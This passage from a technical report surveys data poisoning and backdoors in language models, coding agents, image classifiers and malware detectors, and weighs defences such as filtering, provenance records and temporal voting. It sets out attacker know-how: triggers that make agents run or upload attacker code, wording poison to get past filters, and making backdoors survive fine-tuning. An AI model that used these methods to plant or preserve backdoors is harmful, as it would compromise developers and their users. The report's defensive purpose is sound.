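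The figure of 250 is for a very simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish on command. This is only a nuisance, and a behaviour more useful to an attacker may take many more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, while the open models that Öncel and colleagues updated had originally trained on 2 to 15 trillion. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor lasts through the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They also put the documents straight into the training data, so the documents did not have to get past any filters.

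### Do planted comments reach the training data?

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would survive the steps between a web page and a training set. They considered an attacker who owns no websites and uses software to post comments on other people's. Three things have to happen. The page must accept comments, the software that extracts the main text must keep the comment, and the page must then pass the developer's filters. The chance of all three is the product

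$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The first number comes from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl's December 2025 snapshot, of which 3.4% had comments. For the other two, Graf and colleagues simulated the attack to avoid harming real sites. They replaced the comments in stored copies of pages with their own, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools behind Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. Extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Rules against odd-looking pages then passed 28.8% of the pages, language filters passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, leaving 5.5% of the pages.

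At an overall success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the training set has to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The attacker has to write far fewer comments than that, because 96.6% of the pages have nowhere to post one. An attacker who skips those pages needs about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)).

A real attack would be harder than the simulated one. Only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. The simulation had no spam filters or moderators, which delete much of the automated posting on real sites. It also used pages that the crawler had already visited, whereas a real attack works only if the crawler returns while the comment is still up. Graf and colleagues did post comments to a copy of the blogging software WordPress on their own machines, and the text survived extraction, but the copy's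 default settings allowed anonymous comments.

Combining their survival rate with Souly and colleagues' 250 documents is also risky. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens for the gibberish documents. The comments were also fluent statements, such as a claim that pilots prefer Boeing to Airbus, and gibberish may survive much less often. Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the gibberish attack survived in only 1.2% of documents, compared with 6.7% for the trigger of a different attack meant to produce unsafe answers and 65.3% for the fluent claims.

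Fluent claims can change what a model prefers, though this seems to take more text. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over its rival. When this text made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. For a model of that size, 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 comments in the training set. At the survival rate above, an attacker would have to post around 260,000 comments to get that many in. Fine-tuning both models on clean conversations reduced the gap from 11.2 points to 2.3.

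Graf and colleagues found that poisoning training data through advertisements fails almost completely, even though anyone can pay to put text on thousands of sites this way. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages. In 92.9% of the slots, the page held only an empty placeholder, because the advertisement loads when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run it. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared inside frames whose contents text extraction can't reach. In 5.6% of cases there was some text on the page, but it consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray pieces of code, none of it written by advertisers.

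### Backdoors in agents

A backdoor can do more damage in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, than in a model that only writes text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent download and run an attacker's program.

Researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent, assuming that outsiders can poison web text but not a developer's private training sets.

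One of the two triggers tested was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the computers of people who work at or with that company. With the second trigger, the attacker needs no access to the victim's machine, because the victim's own request supplies the trigger.

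The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an agent sees the trigger and runs the command. Others looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a changelog or a forum answer, and stated that the command belongs with the trigger. With the file-path trigger and 0.1% poison, the attack worked on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model when the documents stated the rule, and on 3.2% when they imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily replaces a habit of response but leaves a stated "fact" intact. Documents that state the rule are also harder to filter because they contain no suspicious chat format.

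The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts for which the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries. If the tries are independent, the average success rate per try is at least about 8%, which is still serious for an agent that handles thousands of requests. With the rare-character trigger, the figure for 32 tries was only 10.5%.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Much larger models might be even more vulnerable, but results from three small models are only weak evidence of this. Ordinary tests would not have exposed the backdoor, because the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

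This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues put 0.0005% of the corpus at 2,500 documents, so 0.1% is about 500,000. They tried smaller amounts only with the rare-character trigger, in single training runs of the largest model. Success in 32 tries was 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase between the last two figures to chance. A trace of the backdoor can survive at very low poison rates, but nobody has yet shown that a few hundred web pages can produce a dependable backdoor in an agent.

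### Poisoned datasets and downloaded models

An attacker can avoid filters on web text by publishing a dataset or a finished model for others to download. *Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026), warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The poison enters after pretraining, when developers adapt a general model to a particular job.

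*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Microsoft's account, tested how well such an attack works when the attacker does all of the adapting. The researchers fine-tuned two open models on a mixture of clean and poisoned coding tasks. This planted the backdoor but made the models worse at coding, so they added a round of reinforcement learning, which restored most or all of the lost ability without removing the backdoor. The agents then carried out the attacker's command up to 96.2% of the time when the trigger appeared. Some poisoned models scored higher than the originals on standard coding tests, so a user who chose by those scores would have picked the poisoned version.

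The attacker here controls the whole training process and only needs the victim to download the model, whereas Hu and colleagues' attacker could only add text to the web. The high success rate is therefore less surprising, and the difficulty for the attacker is winning users' trust rather than getting past filters.

Security software gives limited help. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a malware scanner can find malicious code hidden in a model file but not a backdoor, which is a behaviour that the weights have learned. A developer who downloads a new checkpoint every few months instead of training one has less new data to vet, but therefore has to trust everyone who trained the model.

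### Organised campaigns

In 2026, some people began poisoning training data openly as a protest. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on Poison Fountain, a project that started in January and gives website owners links to hide in their pages. A crawler that follows them receives an almost endless supply of code containing logic errors and other bugs. On the project's website, the people behind it call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they intend to damage it. A source quoted by the news site *The Register* said they work for major American AI companies.

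Publishers who object to crawling can already block crawlers, which denies the developer their pages. Poison Fountain's appeal is that it also lets them make the pages a crawler does take less trustworthy. Landymore left open how many sites would join and whether AI companies could easily remove the material.

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the 250 planted documents competed with almost no clean text because the trigger was so rare. Buggy code has to compete with a huge amount of working code for the same tasks, and the web already contains plenty of bugs, so dilution probably does help the developer here. The result therefore does not mean that 250 pages of buggy code would harm a model. The project is also public, so AI companies can follow the same links, collect samples and train a classifier to recognise them. The 250-document result would be more relevant if participants instead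 attached the bad code to a rare trigger.

Claims that web poisoning has worked need checking, because many chatbots search the web when they answer and can repeat a planted page without having been trained on it. If a chatbot repeats an invented fact the day after someone posts it, it almost certainly found the page by searching, since a new page takes much longer than a day to affect the weights. To show that the poison reached the weights, a tester would have to turn search off and compare a model trained before the page appeared with one trained afterwards. The test is most reliable when the invented fact appears nowhere else.

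### How much do filters stop?

Filters probably stop most planted material. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, the filters removed 94.5% of the pages whose planted comments had survived extraction. Rephrasing removed nearly all of the gibberish. Survival did not rise significantly when a language model revised its comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback.

But the filters also removed 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments, so most poisoned pages failed for reasons unrelated to the planted text, such as being in the wrong language. An attacker can run published filters on a page first and comment only if the page passes. This is easiest against open projects such as Dolma 3, which publish their tools, and harder against companies that keep their filters private.

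Whether removing 94.5% is enough depends on how many documents the attack needs. The table applies Graf and colleagues' survival rates to the attacks described above. The table is only a rough guide because the rates come from short, fluent comments, while the planted documents in the other two studies were longer.

| Documents needed in the training set | Random pages to try | Comments to post, skipping pages without comments |
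|---|---|---|
| 250 (gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues) | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| 2,500 (weakest agent backdoor, Hu and colleagues) | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
| 500,000 (strongest agent backdoor, Hu and colleagues) | 380 million | 13 million |

If 3.4% of the 2.2 billion pages in Common Crawl's November 2026 snapshot accept comments, there are about 75 million such pages. To plant the strongest agent backdoor, an attacker would need to post a comment on one in six of them, which moderators and developers would surely notice. The attacker could publish the documents on new websites instead, but half a million pages on related themes from unfamiliar domains would also stand out. Ordinary filtering is a substantial defence against an attack of that size. It is a weaker defence against an attack that needs only a few hundred documents, because it multiplies the attacker's work by only about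 18, and software can post the extra comments.

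## Whether later updates remove earlier poison

Frequent updates can also work against an attacker. Someone may plant a backdoor in the malware detector's March release, but the company then trains the detector on files from April, May and June. If nobody has tampered with those files, each round of training may erase part of the backdoor, which would otherwise remain for as long as the company used the model.

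### Backdoors in image classifiers

In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) tested this on two standard image datasets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). They trained a neural network on half of the images and then fine-tuned it 15 times on the other half. To imitate drift, they rotated the digits another 4 degrees at each update and shifted the hue of the photographs. Without updates, accuracy fell from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

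The attacker poisoned 10% of the images in one round, either the initial training or the first update, by adding a trigger and a false label. The researchers tried three kinds of trigger. BadNets stamps a small patch on the image, Blend mixes in a faint pattern, and WaNet warps the image so slightly that people hardly notice. Each backdoor planted in the initial training worked at least 99% of the time at first.

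They then measured how many updates each backdoor survived. If *A_j* is the attack's success rate after the *j*-th clean update, the survivability of a backdoor is

$$S_\gamma = \max\{k : A_1, A_2, \ldots, A_k > \gamma\}$$

With γ set to 0.5, survivability is the number of updates after the poisoning stops during which the attack still works more than half the time. Each backdoor was followed for 14 updates, so the highest possible score is 14.

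All three backdoors faded, while accuracy on ordinary images held steady. Backdoors planted in the initial training usually lasted longer than those planted in an update. They faded faster under stronger drift and lasted longer when their triggers were more visible. As the poisoned share rose from zero, survivability first increased, then fell for reasons the researchers could not explain, and at high shares it was zero for every trigger on both datasets.

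The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, had a large effect. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.5 cut survivability to zero in every case, but accuracy after 15 updates dropped from 99% to 91% on the digits and from 92% to 60% on the photographs. A schedule that raises the rate to 0.5 during each update and then lowers it avoided most of this loss, with accuracy at 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs. With this schedule, a single update removed the backdoor in most cases. Training at the usual rate for 20 passes through the data instead of 5 made little difference.

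Survivability is measured in updates rather than days, and each update here used a large set of images. So a company that split one month's files into four weekly updates would not necessarily erase a backdoor four times as fast. Rotating digits is also a much simpler kind of drift than the changes malware authors produce.

### What clean training can and can't correct

Li and colleagues also proved that clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor under certain conditions. Let α be the poisoned share of the original training data, and let σ_p and σ_b measure how sharply the loss curves upwards on poisoned and clean data. The number of clean training steps that bring the model within a distance ε of the model that clean data would have produced is proportional to

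$$\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon\,(\alpha\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b)}$$

If the two curvatures are equal, doubling the poisoned share doubles the number of steps.

The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Poison moves that point. When the poison is gone, the point moves back, and training leads the model there wherever it started. Neural networks do not meet this assumption because their loss has many low points. At some of them, the model can classify all the clean data correctly and still have the backdoor, so clean training has no errors to correct and the backdoor can stay. The proof also assumes that the clean data have not drifted from the original distribution. The experiments with a high share of poison contradicted its prediction that more poison takes longer to remove.

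A linear detector shows how a backdoor can escape correction. When such a detector (of the common type called logistic regression) trains on one program, the gradient for the weight of feature *j* is

$$(p - y)\,x_j$$

where *p* is the predicted probability of malware, *y* is 1 for malware and 0 for harmless software, and *x_j* is the value of the feature. Suppose the trigger is a feature that no honest program has. Then *x_j* is zero in every new file, the gradient is zero, and the weight stays where the attacker left it, however many clean files the company adds. A penalty on large weights, like the λ term in Wang and Chaudhuri's classifier, would shrink it gradually.

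If the attacker instead builds the trigger from feature values that are already common, some new malware will contain part of it. Training on that malware with correct labels counteracts the poison's effect on the weights. A rare trigger should therefore last longer, but the company can notice it more easily in the files.

### Backdoors in language models

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in the open model Pythia that made it switch from English to German. When they continued training the model on clean text, the attack's success rate fell slowly. They had mixed the poisoned documents into the training data in three different ways, each of which produced a nearly perfect backdoor, but the three backdoors faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

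In a separate run, they poisoned five batches near the end of the model's original training and found that success then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. So if success drops ten points between steps 10 and 100, it drops another ten by step 1,000 and another ten by step 10,000. The clean runs in the first experiment lasted at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. Each monthly update in the eleven-year web simulation described earlier used only 2.9 billion tokens, so a backdoor like this could well outlast one such update.

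Fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect. When Souly and colleagues poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the start of fine-tuning and then trained it on 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero. They also fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, to imitate safety training aimed at the planted behaviour. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. However, a real developer would seldom know which behaviour to train against.

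Graf and colleagues measured how much of a planted preference, such as Boeing over Airbus, remained after instruction tuning, which teaches a raw model to answer requests. The table gives results for their highest dose of poison, 0.1% of the training tokens. The middle columns show how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned model preferred the favoured company than a clean model did.

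| Parameters | Before tuning | After tuning | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The planted text in these runs looked like chat transcripts. Planted text without chat labels, which is harder to filter out, had no measurable effect on the largest model after tuning.

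In agents, by contrast, Hu and colleagues found that clean training did not remove the backdoor. They put poisoned models through three clean stages: fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning. With the file-path trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. With the rare-character trigger, the figures were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The attack seldom worked before these stages because the model had not yet learned the chat format. The backdoor appeared after clean fine-tuning taught the model that format.

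The effect of poison after clean training shrank as models got larger in one study and grew in the other. Both studies used small models, and they measured different things. The planted behaviour may matter more than model size. A preference between two companies affects ordinary text, so clean conversations can readily change it, whereas Hu and colleagues' rule involves a trigger that those conversations probably never contained.

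### Backdoors built to last

An attacker who supplies a finished model can design the backdoor to survive later training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three open coding models so that a certain comment in a file makes the agent upload a file of passwords and keys. They then trained the models as a developer would, with 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the attack worked.

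| Model size | At release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 7 billion, strengthened backdoor | not given | 74% | 76% |

Nearly all of the erasing happened during fine-tuning. In two other comparisons, success rose during reinforcement learning, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so chance could explain both increases.

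Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor using the same relation between gradients as Pang and colleagues' attack. Clean training weakens a backdoor when the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor task point in opposite directions, so they trained the model further before release to reduce this conflict. They used 1,200 clean examples of their own and none of the developer's data. Cui, Han and colleagues used a similar idea in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025). They found that ordinary backdoors fade over successive updates, while a trigger chosen to align the gradients kept working after users fine-tuned the model on unrelated tasks.

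Both methods require control of the model before release, which someone uploading files to a public feed does not have. Persistence may also be harder to achieve when each update adds new classes, as in a system that sorts malware into families. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* reports that the best earlier attack assumed that the neurons most important to a task stay stable, which is not true when classes are added. The paper presents a new attack designed for this setting.

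A partly erased backdoor is still dangerous. After all the clean training, the ordinary backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model worked 8% of the time, far below the 50% threshold used in the image experiments. If the attempts were independent, an agent that encountered the trigger ten times would have a 57% chance of uploading the file at least once.

A backdoor that survives clean updates can also be harder to find. Neural Cleanse, a tool that searches a model for hidden triggers, flags models that score above 2. In Li and colleagues' tests, a model with a freshly planted BadNets backdoor scored 3.13, but it scored 1.00 after a single clean update. In Souly and colleagues' tests, the poisoned model at first sometimes switched to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which a tester might have noticed. Clean training soon removed that fault but left the backdoor in place.

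### Repeated poisoning and stored data

Later updates remove poison best when the attacker strikes only once. Li and colleagues found that a backdoor stays intact if the attacker can poison enough of the data at every update. Poisoning two or five updates in a row usually made the backdoor last longer after the poisoning stopped, though not for every trigger.

Survivability also changes what the earlier arithmetic means. An attacker with a 2% chance of success at each monthly update has a 52% chance of at least one success in three years, but the chance that the current release has a working backdoor is lower. If a backdoor survives *s* further updates, the current release has one whenever any of the last *s* + 1 attempts succeeded. With independent attempts, the chance of that is

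$$1-(1-p)^{s+1}$$

With *p* at 2%, this is 2% if the next update always removes the backdoor, 8% if the backdoor survives three updates, and 26% if it survives 14. Removing backdoors quickly therefore shortens each successful attack but doesn't prevent it, which helps little if the attacker needs only a few days.

Poisoned files that stay in the company's archive can restore a backdoor that fine-tuning has removed. Suppose the company fine-tunes every month and retrains from scratch each January on everything it has stored. By December, a backdoor planted in March may be gone, but the January model trains on the March files again and can relearn it. Replaying old text when updating a language model poses a milder version of this problem. If one update contained 250 planted documents and each later update replays 5% of the text from that update, about 12 of the planted documents return each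 time. None of these studies tested whether that is enough to preserve a backdoor.

### One bad batch in a continual learner

Stored data can also protect a model. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that learn new classes one group at a time. They divided the CIFAR10 photographs into five groups of two classes and poisoned the third group by blurring every training image of one class, leaving all the labels correct. The table shows the model's final accuracy on the classes it learned before and after that group.

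| Training method | Earlier classes, clean → poisoned | Later classes, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| One group at a time, no stored images | 62.3% → 43.8% | 63.9% → 50.2% |
| One group at a time, 2,000 stored images | 73.9% → 73.8% | 86.4% → 86.9% |
| All groups together | 93.4% → 93.8% | 92.4% → 92.7% |

Without stored images, two further rounds of clean training did not repair the damage. The model could tell the two classes in the third group apart by blur alone, and the researchers suggest that learning this shortcut made later classes harder to learn. With stored images or joint training, only the poisoned group was affected.

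The attacker must control a large part of a batch, which in this experiment meant every training image in half of its classes. On CIFAR100, a similar collection with 100 classes instead of 10, blurring 80% of the images in the chosen classes did much less harm than blurring all of them. A supplier who provides an entire update could have that much control, but someone uploading to a public feed could not. The company might not notice the attack at once, because test images set aside from the same batch would have the same classes blurred, and the model does reasonably well on those. The protection from stored images also depends on those images being clean, which the experiment guaranteed by poisoning only one group.

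### Which update policies help the defender

Retraining the malware detector from scratch on a limited window of recent data is the most reliable way to remove old poison. With a 12-month window, files planted in March can influence at most 12 monthly releases, and after that neither the files nor the old weights remain. A shorter window removes the files sooner, but the same number of planted files makes up a larger share of the data. A company that retrains on its whole archive keeps training on every planted file it has not found.

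Fine-tuning is less certain to remove a backdoor, which may fade after one update or last through many. It favours the defender when each update includes plenty of clean data and changes the weights substantially, as with the rising and falling learning rate. Training on trusted data last should also help, since fine-tuning accounted for most of the erasure in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. Frequent small updates favour the attacker when they use a low learning rate and include unchecked new files.

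Developers of language models want updates to remove backdoors without erasing older knowledge, but these aims conflict. To prevent forgetting, developers replay older text and keep weight changes small, and Cui and colleagues found that methods designed to reduce forgetting also make backdoors last longer. Replaying only trusted pages would avoid part of the conflict, because the model could keep its older knowledge without training on the planted text again. Limiting weight changes would still help preserve any backdoor already in the model.

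## Checking each update and recovering from a bad one

Later training removes some backdoors but not others, so the company has to check each update before release and be able to undo it afterwards. The table gives a procedure for the malware detector.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Cost each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record where and when each file arrived | Nothing by itself, but it lets the company trace bad files later | Attackers who use many accounts | Storage |
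| Hold new files back | Mistakes that other people correct during the wait | Planted files that nobody notices | Older training data |
| Screen the files | Crude or very large attacks | Planted files that look ordinary | Analysts' time and some good new data |
| Train a candidate model | Short attacks, if older models also get a vote | Slow attacks | One training run |
| Test it against the running model | General damage | Backdoors and other narrow attacks | Fresh trusted labels |
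| Release it in stages | Failures on common software | Backdoors that nobody has used yet | Days of delay |
| Keep the means to go back | Problems that someone reports after release | Problems that nobody finds | Storage for old models and data |

### Recording and holding back new data

For each file, the company should store a hash, the account that supplied it, the source of its label and the time it arrived. Research datasets already include some of this. BODMAS, a standard benchmark for malware drift, gives the date each sample first appeared, according to *Trident*.

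The time of arrival is especially useful because attackers can't easily fake it. Wang and Feizi assume that an attacker can choose when to upload a file but can't backdate it. The company can ensure this by using the time it first obtained the file. It shouldn't rely on a date supplied with the file or printed on a web page, because an attacker could fake either one.

The account is less reliable, since one person can open many accounts. *AI Product Security* (Isaac and Reno, 2023), a guide for developers, recommends accepting data only from verified contributors, which is impossible with a public feed. It also suggests drawing the training and test data at random from a very large group of contributors. If the company uses a random tenth of the incoming files, an attacker who needs 100 planted files in the training set has to upload about 1,000.

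These records take little space. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so hashes for all 2.2 billion pages in Common Crawl's November 2026 snapshot would fill about 70 gigabytes. Keeping the files themselves takes far more space. Isaac and Reno warn that the storage needed for logs can grow quickly and advise deciding in advance how long to keep them. A company that deletes its records after three months can't use them to trace an attack that began six months ago.

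The next step is to wait before training on new data. Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots, to stop attackers from inserting false statements just before the snapshot software copies an article. One is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. An attacker who doesn't know when the software will reach an article has to keep the false statement in place all day. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to revert a bad edit, so the chance that the software copies the article before they do is 2.5/24, or about 10%. Copying English Wikipedia already takes nearly a day, so random order would make the snapshot hardly any older.

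The 10% isn't comparable to the 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues estimated for attacks on the present schedule, because the 6.5% is deliberately low. It assumes timing unfavorable to the attacker wherever the timing is uncertain. Random order protects less well against an attacker who uses several accounts to restore the statement each time an editor removes it.

Their other proposal is to make a first copy of each article, hold it for a day or so, and apply any corrections from trusted moderators before publishing it. Corrections from other users would not count, because an attacker could use the waiting period to remove good text. In the edit logs, editors had reverted 50% of bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so waiting a day would leave 10% of them in the snapshot. However, these figures cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted, and waiting doesn't remove a false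 statement that no editor ever notices. Attackers could also choose rarely edited articles, or languages with few moderators.

A day's delay matters little for an encyclopedia that publishes two snapshots a month. For the malware detector, at the drift rate assumed earlier, a 30-day wait is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 3% of the labels. Waiting can correct some labels because antivirus companies revise their verdicts, but it does not expose a clean-label poisoned file, which already has the right label. The company could hold back only the files from new accounts, although a patient attacker can open accounts months ahead.

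Common Crawl has no moderators, so a developer can't wait for them to make corrections. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users could accept an item only if it appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to plant it on all of them. This would also delay the addition of new information, because true news often appears on only a few sites at first.

File hashes guard against changes made between the check and the training run. They cause no delay, but they also reject harmless changes, such as resizing an image. Perceptual hashes would allow resizing because they stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly. Carlini and colleagues don't recommend them as a defence, however, because an attacker can design a harmful image to match the original's perceptual hash. They recommend public logs of the addresses, captions and hashes in a dataset, so that a hacked publisher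 can't give different users different versions without anyone noticing.

### Why filters confuse drift with attack

After the wait, the company screens the files. Most filters look for outliers. Like Curie, the filter described earlier, they therefore also tend to flag the new programs that the company wants the model to learn from.

Suppose 100,000 files arrive in a month, of which 100 are planted and 5,000 are genuine examples of new software or new malware. A filter flags 90% of the planted files, 60% of the new ones and 1% of the rest. It flags 4,039 files in all, and only 90 of them are planted. If the company discards everything the filter flags, it loses 3,000 of the 5,000 files it most needs to learn from. If analysts check all the flagged files at ten minutes each, the work takes about 670 hours.

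Records of where the data came from make this more manageable. Isaac and Reno advise watching for outliers that keep coming from a small group of contributors. If most of the 90 planted files came from three accounts, analysts could find them by checking a few files from each heavily flagged account. Isaac and Reno also recommend tracking each class's share of the incoming data. They acknowledge that this may not distinguish natural drift from poisoning, but it can prompt someone to investigate.

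Attackers can also design planted files to pass the filter. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes three attacks that got past a wide range of filters, including some that measured how far each example was from its nearest neighbours and others that measured how badly a trained model fitted it. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

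*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) explains why some poisoning attacks get past filters that look for outliers. These filters assume that planted examples lie far from clean ones. An attacker can evade them by placing the planted examples close to one another, so that each has near neighbours, or by making them resemble clean data. A filter that learns what is normal from the incoming files also learns from any planted examples in them.

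Screening is still useful, because many attackers will not design their attacks to evade it. When Koh and colleagues ran older attacks that were not designed to evade filters, the filters stopped them. An attack that raises the error rate from 3% to 24% would also be obvious in any test of the finished model. Backdoors are harder to catch, since a well-made one can pass both the filter and the accuracy test.

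A company that uses a drift detector also has to consider attacks on the detector. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on malware classifiers combined with drift detectors. They found that attacks designed for classifiers work differently against drift detectors, so a company can't assume that tests of one apply to the other.

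### Letting older models outvote new ones

Because some planted files will pass the filter, the company may want to limit how much any one month's data can change its detector. Wang and Feizi designed temporal aggregation for this purpose. Each month, the company trains a new model on that month's data alone. It then classifies programs by a majority vote of the latest 24 models.

Suppose an attack began at most τ months ago. It can have affected only the latest τ models, because the company trained the others before it started. Let *a* be the number of unaffected models that vote for the winning answer and *b* the number that vote for some rival. Even if all τ newer models switch to the rival, the answer can't change as long as

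$$a \ge b + \tau + 1$$

The extra 1 rules out a tie, which the rival label might win. If 13 of the oldest 16 models vote "malicious" and 3 vote "harmless", no attack begun in the last eight months can change the verdict, since 13 ≥ 3 + 8 + 1. Such an attack could add at most eight votes for "harmless", bringing its total to 11.

This guarantee holds no matter how many files the attacker plants. Most other guarantees cover only a limited number of planted examples, often no more than 0.1% of the training set, and an attacker who can upload freely may exceed that.

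The vote also protects against an attack that ended some time ago. If each model trains on one month of data, an attack that lasted six months affects at most six of the 24 models. Longer training windows weaken this protection. If each model trained on 12 months of data, one month of poisoned data could affect 12 models.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on their collection of news headlines. With 24 monthly models, they could prove that a sizeable share of the answers would withstand any attack begun within the previous 8 to 11 months, and that a sizeable share would withstand any attack lasting no more than 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was only slightly below the 54.09% of a single model trained on the latest month.

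Training takes no more compute than usual, because the company trains one new model a month and keeps the old ones. Each classification needs 24 answers instead of one, but this can take little extra compute if the models share most of their parts, as they did in the headline test.

A slow attacker can defeat the vote by planting files every month for 13 months, which can affect 13 of the 24 models, a majority. The poison has to work in each of those models, but that may take only a few files a month, and small uploads are less likely to attract attention.

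The vote also delays the detector's response to new malware, for the same reason that it delays an attacker. If a malware family appears in January and only models trained since then recognise it, those models will not have a majority until the thirteenth month, so the detector will classify the family as harmless for a year. This delay mattered less for headlines, where older models were still useful. With five models instead of 24, the detector could recognise the family after three months, but an attacker could also win the vote after three months. A company could use the 24-model vote for familiar kinds of program and lists of known malicious files for new ones, though these lists miss altered copies.

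### Testing the candidate

Once the company has a candidate, it compares it with the running model on a holdout set of trusted examples. Suppose the set has 2,000 programs and the running model classifies 95% of them correctly. The standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{2000}} \approx 0.0049$$

or about 0.5 percentage points. A one-point fall is therefore only about two standard errors, which is barely visible.

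Testing both models on the same programs helps, because only programs that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. Suppose that, out of 2,000 programs, the running model gets 30 right that the candidate gets wrong, and the candidate gets 10 right that the running model gets wrong. The candidate's accuracy is one percentage point lower, and the standard error of that difference is about √40/2,000, or 0.3 points. The company can be fairly confident that the candidate is worse.

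Narrow attacks remain almost undetectable. An attack that affects 0.1% of inputs would affect about two of the 2,000 programs. To detect a fall of 0.1 points as reliably as a fall of one point, the company would need 100 times as many trusted examples. Labelling 200,000 programs at ten minutes each would take more than 33,000 hours. Even a test set that large would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of its programs.

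The holdout set also goes out of date. A set collected last year measures how well the candidate handles last year's programs, and concept drift may have made some of its labels wrong. If the company rejects every candidate that scores lower on the old set, it may block a good update. Replacing a twelfth of the set each month takes about 28 hours of labelling and keeps every example less than a year old. But the newest part, which best represents current conditions, has only about 167 programs, so accuracy measured on it alone is less precise, with a standard error of about 1.7 points.

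The test files should not come from the feed the company is checking. If they do, an attacker can influence the test as well as the training, as with the blurred photographs described earlier.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

The company can examine the model itself instead of waiting for a trigger to turn up in a test. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research body IARPA, spent several years developing ways to do this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, concludes that detection is feasible but unreliable, and that nobody has solved removal.

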